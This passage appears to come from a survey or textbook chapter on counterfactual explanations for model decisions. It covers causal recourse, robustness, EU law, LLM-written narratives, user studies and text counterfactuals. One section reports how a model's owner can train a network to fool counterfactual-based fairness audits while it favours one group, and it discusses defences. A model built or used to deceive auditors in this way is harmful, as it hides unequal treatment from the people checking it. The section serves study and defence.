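DiCE and FACE perform as their designs suggest. DiCE's counterfactuals are close to the original input and change about two features, while FACE's are three times as far away, change eight, and have the best feasibility score. The Wachter method's result is surprising. Its distance measure should favour few changes, yet it changed more than fourteen features and found a counterfactual in barely a third of cases. The data have many categorical features, which gradient descent handles poorly, and the result also depends on the particular implementation. These results don't show that the objective itself is poor, because DiCE minimises a similar one and performs well.

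As part of their benchmark, Ahmed and colleagues check their implementation of each method before comparing methods. They extract the main claims of the original paper and rerun its experiments to see whether their version supports those claims. They note that earlier libraries had no systematic check of this kind.

Averages can also mislead because a search that fails often ends near its starting point, and so appears to have found a very close counterfactual. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), DiCE scored higher than a new method on closeness, 0.917 to 0.900, but only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid. Measuring distance only on valid counterfactuals, and comparing two methods only on cases that both solved, avoids this problem. Mothilal and colleagues did this when they compared DiCE with an integer program, counting only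 the people for whom the program returned as many counterfactuals as requested.

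## Checking that a person could act on a counterfactual

The loan applicant in the worked example earns 40, owes 12 and has spent one year in her job. The bank has told her that an income of 60 would have got her the loan. Her employer won't raise her pay by half, so she finds a new job that pays 60 and applies again. Her time in the job is now 0, and her score is

0.05 · 60 − 0.10 · 12 + 0.20 · 0 − 2 = −0.2

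The bank refuses her a second time because, in a new job, she needed an income of 64. The counterfactual was valid and minimal, and plenty of real customers may earn 60 after a year in their job. It was still bad advice because it assumed that her time in the job would stay the same, but she raised her income by changing jobs.

### Actions with side effects

A structural causal model describes such side effects with one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its causes and a background term, a number that stands for everything else about this person that affects the feature. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use these models to search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. Recourse means the actions by which a person could obtain a different decision. They treat an action as an intervention, which replaces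 one feature's equation with a fixed value. The remaining equations then determine the new values of the features that depend on it.

Suppose that pay at the applicant's firm rises by 1 with each year of service, so that income = years in job + *u*, where *u* is her background term. Karimi and colleagues compute the result of an action in three steps. First, they infer *u* from the facts. She earns 40 after one year, so *u* must be 39. Second, they apply the action, here setting her years in the job to 5. Third, they recompute everything downstream with *u* unchanged, which gives an income of 44 and a score of 2.2 − 1.2 + 1.0 − 2 = 0. She therefore needs four more years, whereas a search that ignores the link between service and pay would return five. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) uses the term structural counterfactual for a statement about an intervention in a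 hypothetical world where the background terms keep their actual values.

Changing jobs replaces two equations at once, because it sets her years of employment to 0 and her income to whatever the new employer pays. Karimi and colleagues mention the case of a better-paid job but leave such joint interventions to later work.

The search for an action minimises the effort it takes the person rather than the distance between two inputs, and the two measures can rank options differently. If the applicant moves to a job that pays 64, her new record lies 1.83 MADs from her present one: 1.5 for the extra income and 0.33 for the lost year. Five more years in her present job would move her record less, by 1.67. But losing the year takes no effort, so if the measure counts only what she has to achieve, the new job scores 1.5 and becomes the better option.

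Side effects can also reduce the change a person needs to make. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short, and the usual methods would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people like this applicant save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, and together these just reach the threshold. Karimi and colleagues measure the size of a change by dividing it by the range of the feature, and by this measure the raise is about half as large as saving another $5,000 directly.

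They also prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual will generally produce the input it describes only if no other feature depends on them. Otherwise the person would have to keep the dependent features from changing, which may be expensive or impossible. For example, if a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to match the higher altitude in a counterfactual, the paddy also gets colder, by about one degree for every 100 metres, and the predicted yield may not improve.

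On a German credit dataset, Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of search for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Actions taken straight from counterfactuals required 39 per cent more effort on average than the best interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. Following the counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years for his loan of $1,938. With the best intervention, he would have waited one year and asked for $800 less, which would also have shortened the repayment period from 24 months to 22. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because Karimi and colleagues had also proved that the best intervention can't require more effort than a counterfactual-based action that works. Nobody in the experiment tried to get a loan, and the percentages depend on a causal diagram that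 the researchers assumed and on equations that they fitted by linear regression.

Causal models also allow a finer division of features than the permitted set described earlier, which only separates fixed features from changeable ones. Race is immutable, while a bank balance is actionable because a person can change it directly. A credit score falls between the two because a person can't set it directly, but it changes when their salary or savings change. A search that treats the credit score as fixed will miss this effect, and one that lets it vary freely may produce a recommendation to raise the score without any steps for doing so.

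The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the causal model. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known and that no hidden factor influences several features at once, but they acknowledge that the true model is rarely known. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) offers two methods that require less causal knowledge. One averages over a family of possible equations, which gives a range of outcomes for the applicant, each with a probability. The other estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to her. Ignoring causes also means making an assumption, namely that the features do not affect each other. A bank with no causal model can at least state the assumptions behind its figure, for example that an income of 60 would be enough if she has still been in her job for a year and owes no more than 12.

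### Counterfactuals that stop being valid

Suppose instead that the applicant stays where she is and her employer raises her pay to 60. The raise takes eight months, and in the meantime the bank retrains its model on newer data. The weights stay the same, but the constant moves from −2 to −2.2. Her score is now −0.2, and the bank refuses her although she did exactly what it described. A minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so a slight shift of the boundary in the wrong direction makes it invalid. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to early 2024, distinguish four kinds of robustness that a counterfactual may need.

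Robustness to model changes has received the most attention. It requires that a counterfactual stay valid when the model changes slightly, usually through retraining on somewhat different data, but sometimes because people have asked for their records to be deleted. The usual measure is validity after retraining, the percentage of counterfactuals that still change the decision after the model is updated. With the new constant, the applicant would have needed an income of 64, or 68 if she had also changed jobs.

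Model multiplicity means that several models can be about equally accurate and still treat the same person differently. Imagine that the bank has a second model that is as accurate as the first:

score = 0.04 · income − 0.15 · debt + 0.20 · years in job − 1

The second model also gives the applicant −1 today. With an income of 60 she would score −0.2, so the counterfactual from the first model fails on the second. An income of 65 would satisfy both, and so would repaying 10 of debt. Theoretical results in the survey show that realistic counterfactuals are more likely than the closest ones to remain valid under alternative models, but they require larger changes, and in experiments well under 100 per cent of them remained valid. For certain neural networks, researchers can join all the models into one large network and search it for a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be valid for every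 one of them, but this problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method for solving it is known.

The problem is harder when the models also disagree about the original decision, because the bank must first settle which decision to explain. Jiang and colleagues have proposed choosing a group of models that agree about the applicant and whose counterfactuals are all valid for one another, then using that group's decision. This can overrule the majority of the models. It is doubtful that a bank could defend that to a customer, but with a majority vote, a counterfactual for the combined decision may be invalid for some of the models that produced that decision.

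People also rarely hit a target exactly. The applicant might end up with 59.5 instead of 60, because pay scales have steps or part of her pay is a bonus. A counterfactual is robust to noisy execution if the decision stays the same when the result is slightly off. One measure is the invalidation rate, which is roughly the chance that a random error undoes the new decision. If her final income varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2, she fails half the time when she aims for 60, about 16 per cent of the time at 62, and about 2 per cent at 64. One method in the survey lets the person choose this rate, so that someone who would find a higher income very hard to reach can accept more risk. Stricter methods check that no error up to a given size can reverse the decision, however unlikely the error is. Protection against these errors does not in general protect against retraining,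 even for linear models.

The last kind, robustness to input changes, requires that nearly identical applicants receive similar counterfactuals. It would be hard to justify telling one to repay 10 of debt and the other to stay in her job for five years. The usual measure is the average distance between the counterfactuals of similar people. Giving each applicant only the nearest counterfactual can't always meet this requirement, because someone halfway between two regions of approval is equally close to both, and a tiny difference determines which is nearest. Giving each applicant a varied set of counterfactuals helps, because two similar applicants can then receive similar sets even where their nearest options differ.

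### A guarantee and its price

In 2023 the same four researchers published a method for finding counterfactuals that are guaranteed to stay valid under limited changes to the model. They call a counterfactual Δ-robust if it stays valid for every model whose parameters differ from the current ones by at most a fixed bound δ. The method finds an ordinary counterfactual and tests whether it is Δ-robust. If it isn't, the method raises the score a counterfactual must get from the model and searches again, until one passes. For a neural network, the test solves an integer program that covers all the permitted parameter changes, not just a sample.

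The bank's model is simple enough that the test can be done by hand. Suppose each of its four numbers (three weights and the constant) can move by up to 0.005. In the worst case for the applicant, the weight on income falls to 0.045, the weight on debt becomes −0.105, the weight on years falls to 0.195 and the constant drops to −2.005. With an income of 60 her score would then be −0.37, so the ordinary counterfactual fails the test. If the search raises the required score in steps of 0.1, it tries incomes of 62, 64, 66 and 68, which all fail, and stops at 70, which passes. The lowest income that passes is about 68.2, which is 1.76 MADs from her present income, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary counterfactual. The guarantee therefore makes the change she needs about two fifths larger. If only the constant could move, by up to 0.2, an income of 64 would be enough and the change would be one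 fifth larger.

How much a person must change therefore depends on the bound, which someone has to choose. If every parameter could move by 0.05, the weight on income could fall to zero, and no raise by itself would pass the test, however large. A low bound gives advice that is easier to follow, but ordinary retraining may overturn it. Retraining a neural network from a new random start can change its parameters far more than any practical bound allows, even if its decisions about most people stay the same. For such cases, other researchers look for counterfactuals whose neighbours also get high scores that vary little, but they can guarantee only a high probability that these counterfactuals will stay valid.

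Robust counterfactuals are not always farther from the person's original data, however. According to Jiang and colleagues, several robust methods for neural networks often found closer counterfactuals than ordinary methods did, presumably because the ordinary search had missed them. The exact test also requires more computation and full access to the model. Most of the papers in the survey compared their method with no more than two other robust methods, and none tested how fragile counterfactuals affect real users. A bank could avoid much of the problem by promising to honour the figure it gives an applicant for a year, even if the model changes.

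### Hiding unequal treatment

Counterfactuals can also help test whether a model is fair. An auditor computes one for each person refused a loan and compares how much two groups would have to change, on average, to be approved. If women have to change much more than men, the model puts them at a disadvantage that a comparison of refusal rates might not reveal. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's owner can train it to pass this audit while it favours one group.

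The trick exploits search methods, such as Wachter's and DiCE, that start from the person's own record and improve the candidate step by step, so they can get stuck far from the best answer. Slack and colleagues trained a neural network together with a small fixed shift to the input. When the search starts from the original records, it finds distant counterfactuals for both groups, so the auditor sees equal treatment. If the owner first adds the shift to the favoured group's records, the search finds close counterfactuals for that group. In one illustration with loan data, the shift adds half a year to a man's age.

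Their main test used data on US communities, with 99 numerical features. The models predicted whether a community had violent crime, and the protected group was communities where more than half the residents were black. They trained a separate model to deceive each of four search methods. The table shows the average distance to a counterfactual and each model's accuracy on new data. An ordinary model was 81.2 per cent accurate.

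| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Others, after the shift | Reduction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 80.9 |
| Wachter, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 77.9 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 79.2 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 81.1 |

An auditor who used the Wachter method would find a difference of about 1 per cent between the groups, while the owner could offer one group counterfactuals twenty times closer. The manipulation worked less well on DiCE, where the protected group was visibly worse off even before the shift. On German credit data, where the search could use only seven features, the shift roughly halved the distance to the counterfactuals. The models aimed at the Wachter method and DiCE lost almost no accuracy, but the second model in the table lost more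 than three percentage points, although Slack and colleagues say that the attack does not reduce accuracy.

Of the defences tested, adding random noise to the starting point worked best. The reduction for the Wachter method fell to 1.2×, and the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to 75.3 per cent. Starting from the average of the approved cases hardly helped, as the reduction was still 16.9×. Letting the search use fewer features also weakened the attack, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent. An owner who means to deceive also has no reason to choose a smaller network unless a regulator requires it.

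The attack assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this reasonable where public bodies publish their tests, but they did not establish whether the attack would also work against a method the model was not trained against. They call for methods that guarantee the best answer. An exact search, such as integer programming, would find the closer counterfactual instead of stopping at the distant one, which makes it worth the extra computing time in an audit. Where the model is too large for an exact search, the auditor can at least run several methods from random starting points and keep the closest counterfactual for each person.

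### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contract and consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules can apply to a credit agency as well as the company that rejects a customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated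 decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

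Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It allows the Austrian court to find an explanation clear enough if it tells the woman how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, but it does not require this kind of explanation. A single counterfactual may still be inadequate. "With an income of 60 you would have been approved" is intelligible, but it does not reveal that the bank also used the applicant's debt and her time in the job. A safer notice would list all the data used and give a change for each feature: 20 more income, 10 less debt or 5 more years in the job, with everything else the same. Since the explanation must concern the procedure actually applied, the bank should also compute these figures on the model that made the decision, not on a simplified copy.

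If the bank believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other customers' data, it cannot simply refuse to explain. It has to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. Counterfactuals reveal much less about a model than its formula does, although someone who collected enough of them could reconstruct a simple model like the bank's.

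Article 15 thus leaves room for counterfactuals, but they can't satisfy Article 22 on their own. A counterfactual may give the applicant grounds to contest a decision, for example if it shows her that the bank recorded her debt wrongly, but the bank still needs a person who can consider her objection and change the outcome. The judgment connects the explanation to her right to contest the decision, not to her chances if she applies again. The test in paragraph 62 is what would have led to a different result, and an income of 60 meets it even if the bank has since retrained its model. A bank could therefore meet its duty under Article 15 with a figure that would no longer get the applicant approved once she changed jobs.

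Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to demand from the deployer, here the bank, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and applies when a decision based on a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so a loan officer's involvement would not rule out the right.

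On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, which is still the general start date in the amended timetable given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is not in those sections, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are, and for Annex III systems these apply only from 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A bank would probably tell an applicant who invoked Article 86 today that its software is not yet legally high-risk, so December 2027 is the more realistic date for lenders to plan around. Even then, the amended Article 111(2) exempts systems that were already in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly.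 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A counterfactual would supply only part of what Article 86 requires. A set of changes covering income, debt and years in the job could convey the main elements of the decision, at least for a model with three features. The bank would still have to explain the system's role in words, such as whether the score alone decided the application or a loan officer could have overruled it.

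## Wording explanations and testing them on people

A program that computes a counterfactual returns a row of values, which still has to be put into words for the loan applicant. The simplest way is to use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills by comparing the counterfactual with the original input. The result might be "If your income had been 60 instead of 40, with your debt and your time in the job unchanged, you would have been approved."

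Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used a template to explain the decisions of an app that estimates whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. They changed one feature of a case in fixed steps, such as one unit of alcohol or 15 kilograms of body weight, until the decision changed. They then put the old and new values into a sentence beginning "If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4 units". A bank can check a template once and use it for every customer, because the template adds nothing to the values inserted into it. But templates work poorly for long lists of changes, such as those FACE often produces.

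### Narratives written by language models

Film recommendations produce even longer lists. Here a counterfactual is a set of films whose deletion from someone's viewing history would push a program's top suggestion out of the top five. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of searching for these sets. Successful searches deleted 10 to 21 films on average. The researchers then had small language models condense each set into a phrase, such as "Because you watched comedy and drama films from 1990s".

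The phrases read well but often described the wrong films. Linguistic quality scored between 0.59 and 0.91 out of 1, depending on the search method and language model, while only 29 to 52 per cent of the deleted films matched the description. The phrase about comedies and dramas matched 53 per cent of the deleted films but also 45 per cent of the films that stayed, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Another phrase, "adventure romances from 1995", received the top score for language but matched only 12 per cent of the deleted films. The models were given only genres and release years, which limits how well any phrase could fit. None of the measures tests whether deleting the films that match a phrase would displace the suggestion, as deleting the original list did.

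In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), Fredes and Vitrià had OpenAI's GPT-4o write advice from one, three or five counterfactuals computed with DiCE. GPT-4o first listed the apparent reasons the decision changed. It then wrote a short program to count how many of the counterfactuals fit each reason, and used the counts to decide what the advice should stress.

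Their sample case shows what can go wrong. A model had predicted that a married 41-year-old man in a blue-collar job earned less than $50,000 a year. Only one of the five counterfactuals made him divorced, and it also gave him a professional job, but GPT-4o wrote that divorced people have higher incomes "even with the same education and occupation". Another counterfactual changed his sex to female. GPT-4o left this out of its advice, so someone checking the model for bias would have missed it. GPT-4o also wrote that working more hours can help, although the only counterfactuals that changed his hours cut them from 30 a week to 16 and 19.

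Even without such errors, a narrative can split a counterfactual into changes that don't work separately. The loan applicant might be approved if she combined a modest raise, a small repayment and some extra time in her job, but if a language model presents these as three separate tips, she may follow one and be no better off. GPT-4o's advice separated the divorce from the professional job in this way, although only the two together had changed the prediction. It also described how people earn more money in general, but the counterfactuals showed only how one model makes its predictions.

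### Checking the text

Fredes and Vitrià checked the advice by trying to rebuild a counterfactual from it. They gave GPT-4o the original record, a description of the dataset and the finished advice, asked it for a record that would get the other decision, and ran the target model on the result. Between 72 and 93 per cent of these records were valid, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. This is a weak test. In the sample case, the rebuilt record passed despite the errors in the advice, and it changed education, occupation and type of employer, more than any of the five original counterfactuals had changed. GPT-4o could also draw on the general link between education and income, so it might have produced a valid record without using the advice. The experiments did not include a run without the advice to rule this out.

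A stricter check compares each claim in the text with the computed values. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, do this for narratives about SHAP scores. A language model extracts the rank, direction of influence and value that the narrative gives for each feature. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and a language model then revises the text. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the check flagged 30 in 100 narratives before revision, 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

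The extraction step also makes mistakes, mostly by flagging correct narratives, but a majority vote among five language models reduced them. When He and Martens added an agent that asked for smoother prose, the ranks became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Their check also accepts vague wording, because a word like "many" gives the code no number to compare.

For a counterfactual, the code would compare the old and new values of every changed feature. It should reject a text that omits a change, adds one, or presents changes that only work together as alternatives. The bank should then run the target model on the input as the text describes it. These checks seem safer than relying on several drafts to correct one another, as *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* proposes. All the drafts may contain the same error. If only one feature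 changes, a template avoids the problem.

### What user studies measure

A correctly worded explanation may still be useless to its reader. Studies of whether explanations help people measure three things, and often mix them. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, trust it or find it helpful. Task performance is how well they do their own task after seeing explanations. Prediction is whether they can tell what the target model will decide about other inputs, and it is the most direct evidence that they have understood the model.

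Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found user studies in only 36. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people and 7 compared it with another method on people. The rest relied on computed measures such as distance, assuming that these reflect what people find helpful. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which distance measure best matches people's sense of closeness.

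In a study by Förster and colleagues, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one. This suggests that Wachter and colleagues' preference for few changes can go too far, although the ratings measure only satisfaction.

### Counterfactual against causal explanations

Warren and colleagues measured both prediction and satisfaction. They divided 127 people into three groups and showed each person descriptions of 40 drinkers, giving their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. Participants guessed whether the app would judge each drinker to be over or under the limit, then saw its decision. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, and another saw a causal one, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The third group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new drinkers,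 without feedback or explanations. The table gives accuracy over both rounds and the average total on each rating scale.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the bare decision, a small but statistically reliable gain. Accuracy did not differ reliably between counterfactual and causal explanations, but people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals and trusted them more. Ratings alone would therefore have made counterfactuals look much better than causal explanations. Practice improved predictions about gender or a full stomach, but not those about amounts (weight, units or drinking time), whichever explanation people had seen. This is discouraging for lenders, because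 most of the features they have to explain are amounts.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether it matters how familiar people are with the subject. Half of their 177 participants saw the alcohol app, and the others saw the same cases relabelled as chemicals, so that units of alcohol became pH and the question was whether a chemical was safe to handle. Everyone rated the explanations of 16 cases and then predicted the decisions for 16 new ones. People again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted no better with them. They were right 66 per cent of the time about alcohol and 56 per cent about chemicals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations contained no figures, so people were told that a drinker would have been over the limit with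 "more units", but not how many.

A second experiment, with 173 new participants, measured task performance. People imagined that each case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. A decision counted as accurate if it agreed with the app's, and this time people who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate overall. The advantage came from cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit. Causal explanations worked better for bad outcomes. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome, and a counterfactual mentions it only when the real outcome was good. A loan refusal is a bad outcome, so this experiment gives little support to the usual practice of explaining refusals with counterfactuals.

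In two further experiments, the app made the wrong decision every time. People agreed with it less often about alcohol than about chemicals, and found its explanations about alcohol less helpful. They were more likely to accept a wrong decision and its explanation when they knew little about the subject.

### The closest counterfactual or a realistic one

Many methods give up some closeness to make a counterfactual more realistic. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether this helps people learn, using a game in which players feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks. Growth depends on the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chooses one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players don't know this rule.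 After every second round, the game shows them choices that would have worked better. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) had already shown with this game that players do better with counterfactuals than without any explanation.

One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw realistic ones, which had to come from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 74, after excluding those who had rushed, failed attention checks or repeated the same answers. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals built up larger packs, with a clear difference in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the realistic ones to teach more. Both groups rated the explanations about equally helpful.

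The closest counterfactuals differed less from what players had just done, which may have made them easier to apply in the next round. Although the players who saw them played better, they averaged only 2.85 correct answers out of 5 when asked which plants mattered, which is not reliably better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

The experiment shows that realism can make counterfactuals worse at teaching people how a model behaves, but I would not conclude that banks should stop looking for realistic ones. A loan applicant knows which combinations of income and work history are normal, whereas nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat. She also can't choose any combination of income and debts, as a player can with leaves in the next round.

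### Predicting the target model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to isolate how much an explanation helps people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed a version in which people edit the input themselves to change the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edited inputs instead, because predictions are easier to collect and score than edits.

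In the forward test, people study 16 examples with the model's outputs, predict its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, study the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predict the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predict the model's outputs for altered inputs twice, the second time with explanations of its outputs for the original inputs. In both tests, the simulatability gain is accuracy in the second round minus accuracy in the first.

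Earlier studies often showed people an explanation of the output they had to predict. This makes the task trivial with a method such as LIME, which displays the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal never explained the output that people had to predict. They also chose inputs so that the model was right half the time, so people could not score well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes altered the model's output. People had to answer every question, so a method could not gain from explanations that apply to only a few cases.

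The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gives weights for the five features that matter most near the input.
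- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the output will probably stay the same.
- Prototype uses a model that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar example.
- Decision Boundary finds an altered input with a different output and shows the edits that lead to it, one at a time.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table shows the gains in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both types of data.

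| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant, and even they need caution. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 13 points, and twenty comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance even if no method helped. The study therefore can't show that the other methods are useless, but it gives little reason to assume that an untested explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

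Decision Boundary is the method most like a counterfactual explanation, yet it raised people's accuracy on counterfactual questions by only 2.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 12. One test item suggests a possible reason. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output became negative. Decision Boundary had shown a different negative version, in which the film was "sappy" and "simple in link but unique". It is hard to tell from that version how the changes in the test item would affect the output. Anchor's rule relied only on the word "bittersweet", which was not in the altered version, so the rule did not apply. After seeing explanations, people answered this item correctly 7 times out of 13.

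The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. These ratings did not predict whether participants answered the counterfactual question correctly. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings, including 5.1 for tabular data, where they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Researchers later tested self-explanations in a similar way, in one case with 28 people.

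### Testing since 2021

Researchers have partly answered Keane and colleagues' complaint. The experiments on the alcohol app and the alien game had larger samples and proper comparison groups. But they mostly tested counterfactuals as a form of explanation, and only the alien game experiment compared two ways of computing them. The 2026 *CEL* benchmark relied on computed measures. In November 2026, Cahlik and colleagues found that evaluations of counterfactuals for recommendations still concentrate on success rates and the number of edits.

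*Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) describes a dataset in which more than 200 people rated counterfactual explanations for qualities such as feasibility, completeness, trust and overall satisfaction. Domnich and colleagues trained language models to predict these ratings, which would let developers evaluate new explanations without recruiting people each time. The predicted ratings could help a bank find wording that its customers like. To learn whether customers understand its decision model any better, the bank would still have to ask them to predict the model's decisions, because ratings were a poor guide to understanding in the experiments of Warren and colleagues and of Hase and Bansal.

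## Writing counterfactual versions of a text

A program can alter a loan application by raising its income field from 40 to 60, but a film review has only words. To explain why a classifier labelled a review "positive", someone has to write a nearly identical review that the classifier labels "negative". *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) adapts Wachter and colleagues' definition to text. Under its definition, the new text must come from the same domain (here, film reviews), and the classifier's confidence in the new label must exceed a set threshold.

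### Why the methods for tables do not carry over

Gradient descent finds a counterfactual for a table by moving the input in small steps. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a program can compute a gradient for text too, but a small step away from "superb" leads to a list of numbers that belongs to no word. The program can therefore use the gradient only as a guide to which words to replace. It then has to try actual words, and there are too many combinations to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 7 million ways to replace one word in a 230-word review and about 24 trillion ways to replace two.

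Most of these replacements produce nonsense. HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking classifiers, uses gradients to pick the replacements that affect the classifier most, regardless of how the result reads. CLOSS, from 2021, has a language model propose words that fit the gap and then chooses among them. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared these two with newer methods on classifiers built from BERT, an early language model from Google. Word substitution reliably changed the label. Language models given only an instruction wrote more natural text but often failed to change the label.

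Distance is also ambiguous, because two texts can be close in wording but far apart in meaning, as when "dreadful" replaces "superb", or the reverse, as when a paraphrase changes every word. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measure closeness both ways, by counting edits and by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. They do not claim that any of their counterfactuals is the closest one. For texts, "minimal" nearly always means the smallest edit that a search found.

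### One review from start to finish

Take the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and I enjoyed every minute. 8/10". It has 15 words, counting the rating as one. Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.94 probability of being positive and labels a review negative when this probability falls below 0.5.

The editor first looks for the words that most affect the prediction, for example by deleting each word in turn and running the classifier again. Suppose the probability falls most when "superb", "enjoyed" or "8/10" is deleted. The editor then replaces some of these words and runs the classifier on each new version. The table shows four attempts, with invented figures.

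| Edit | Probability of "positive" | Distance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" → "wooden" | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| "superb" → "refund" | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| "but" deleted, "superb" → "wooden", "enjoyed" → "regretted" | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| "8/10" → "3/10" | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

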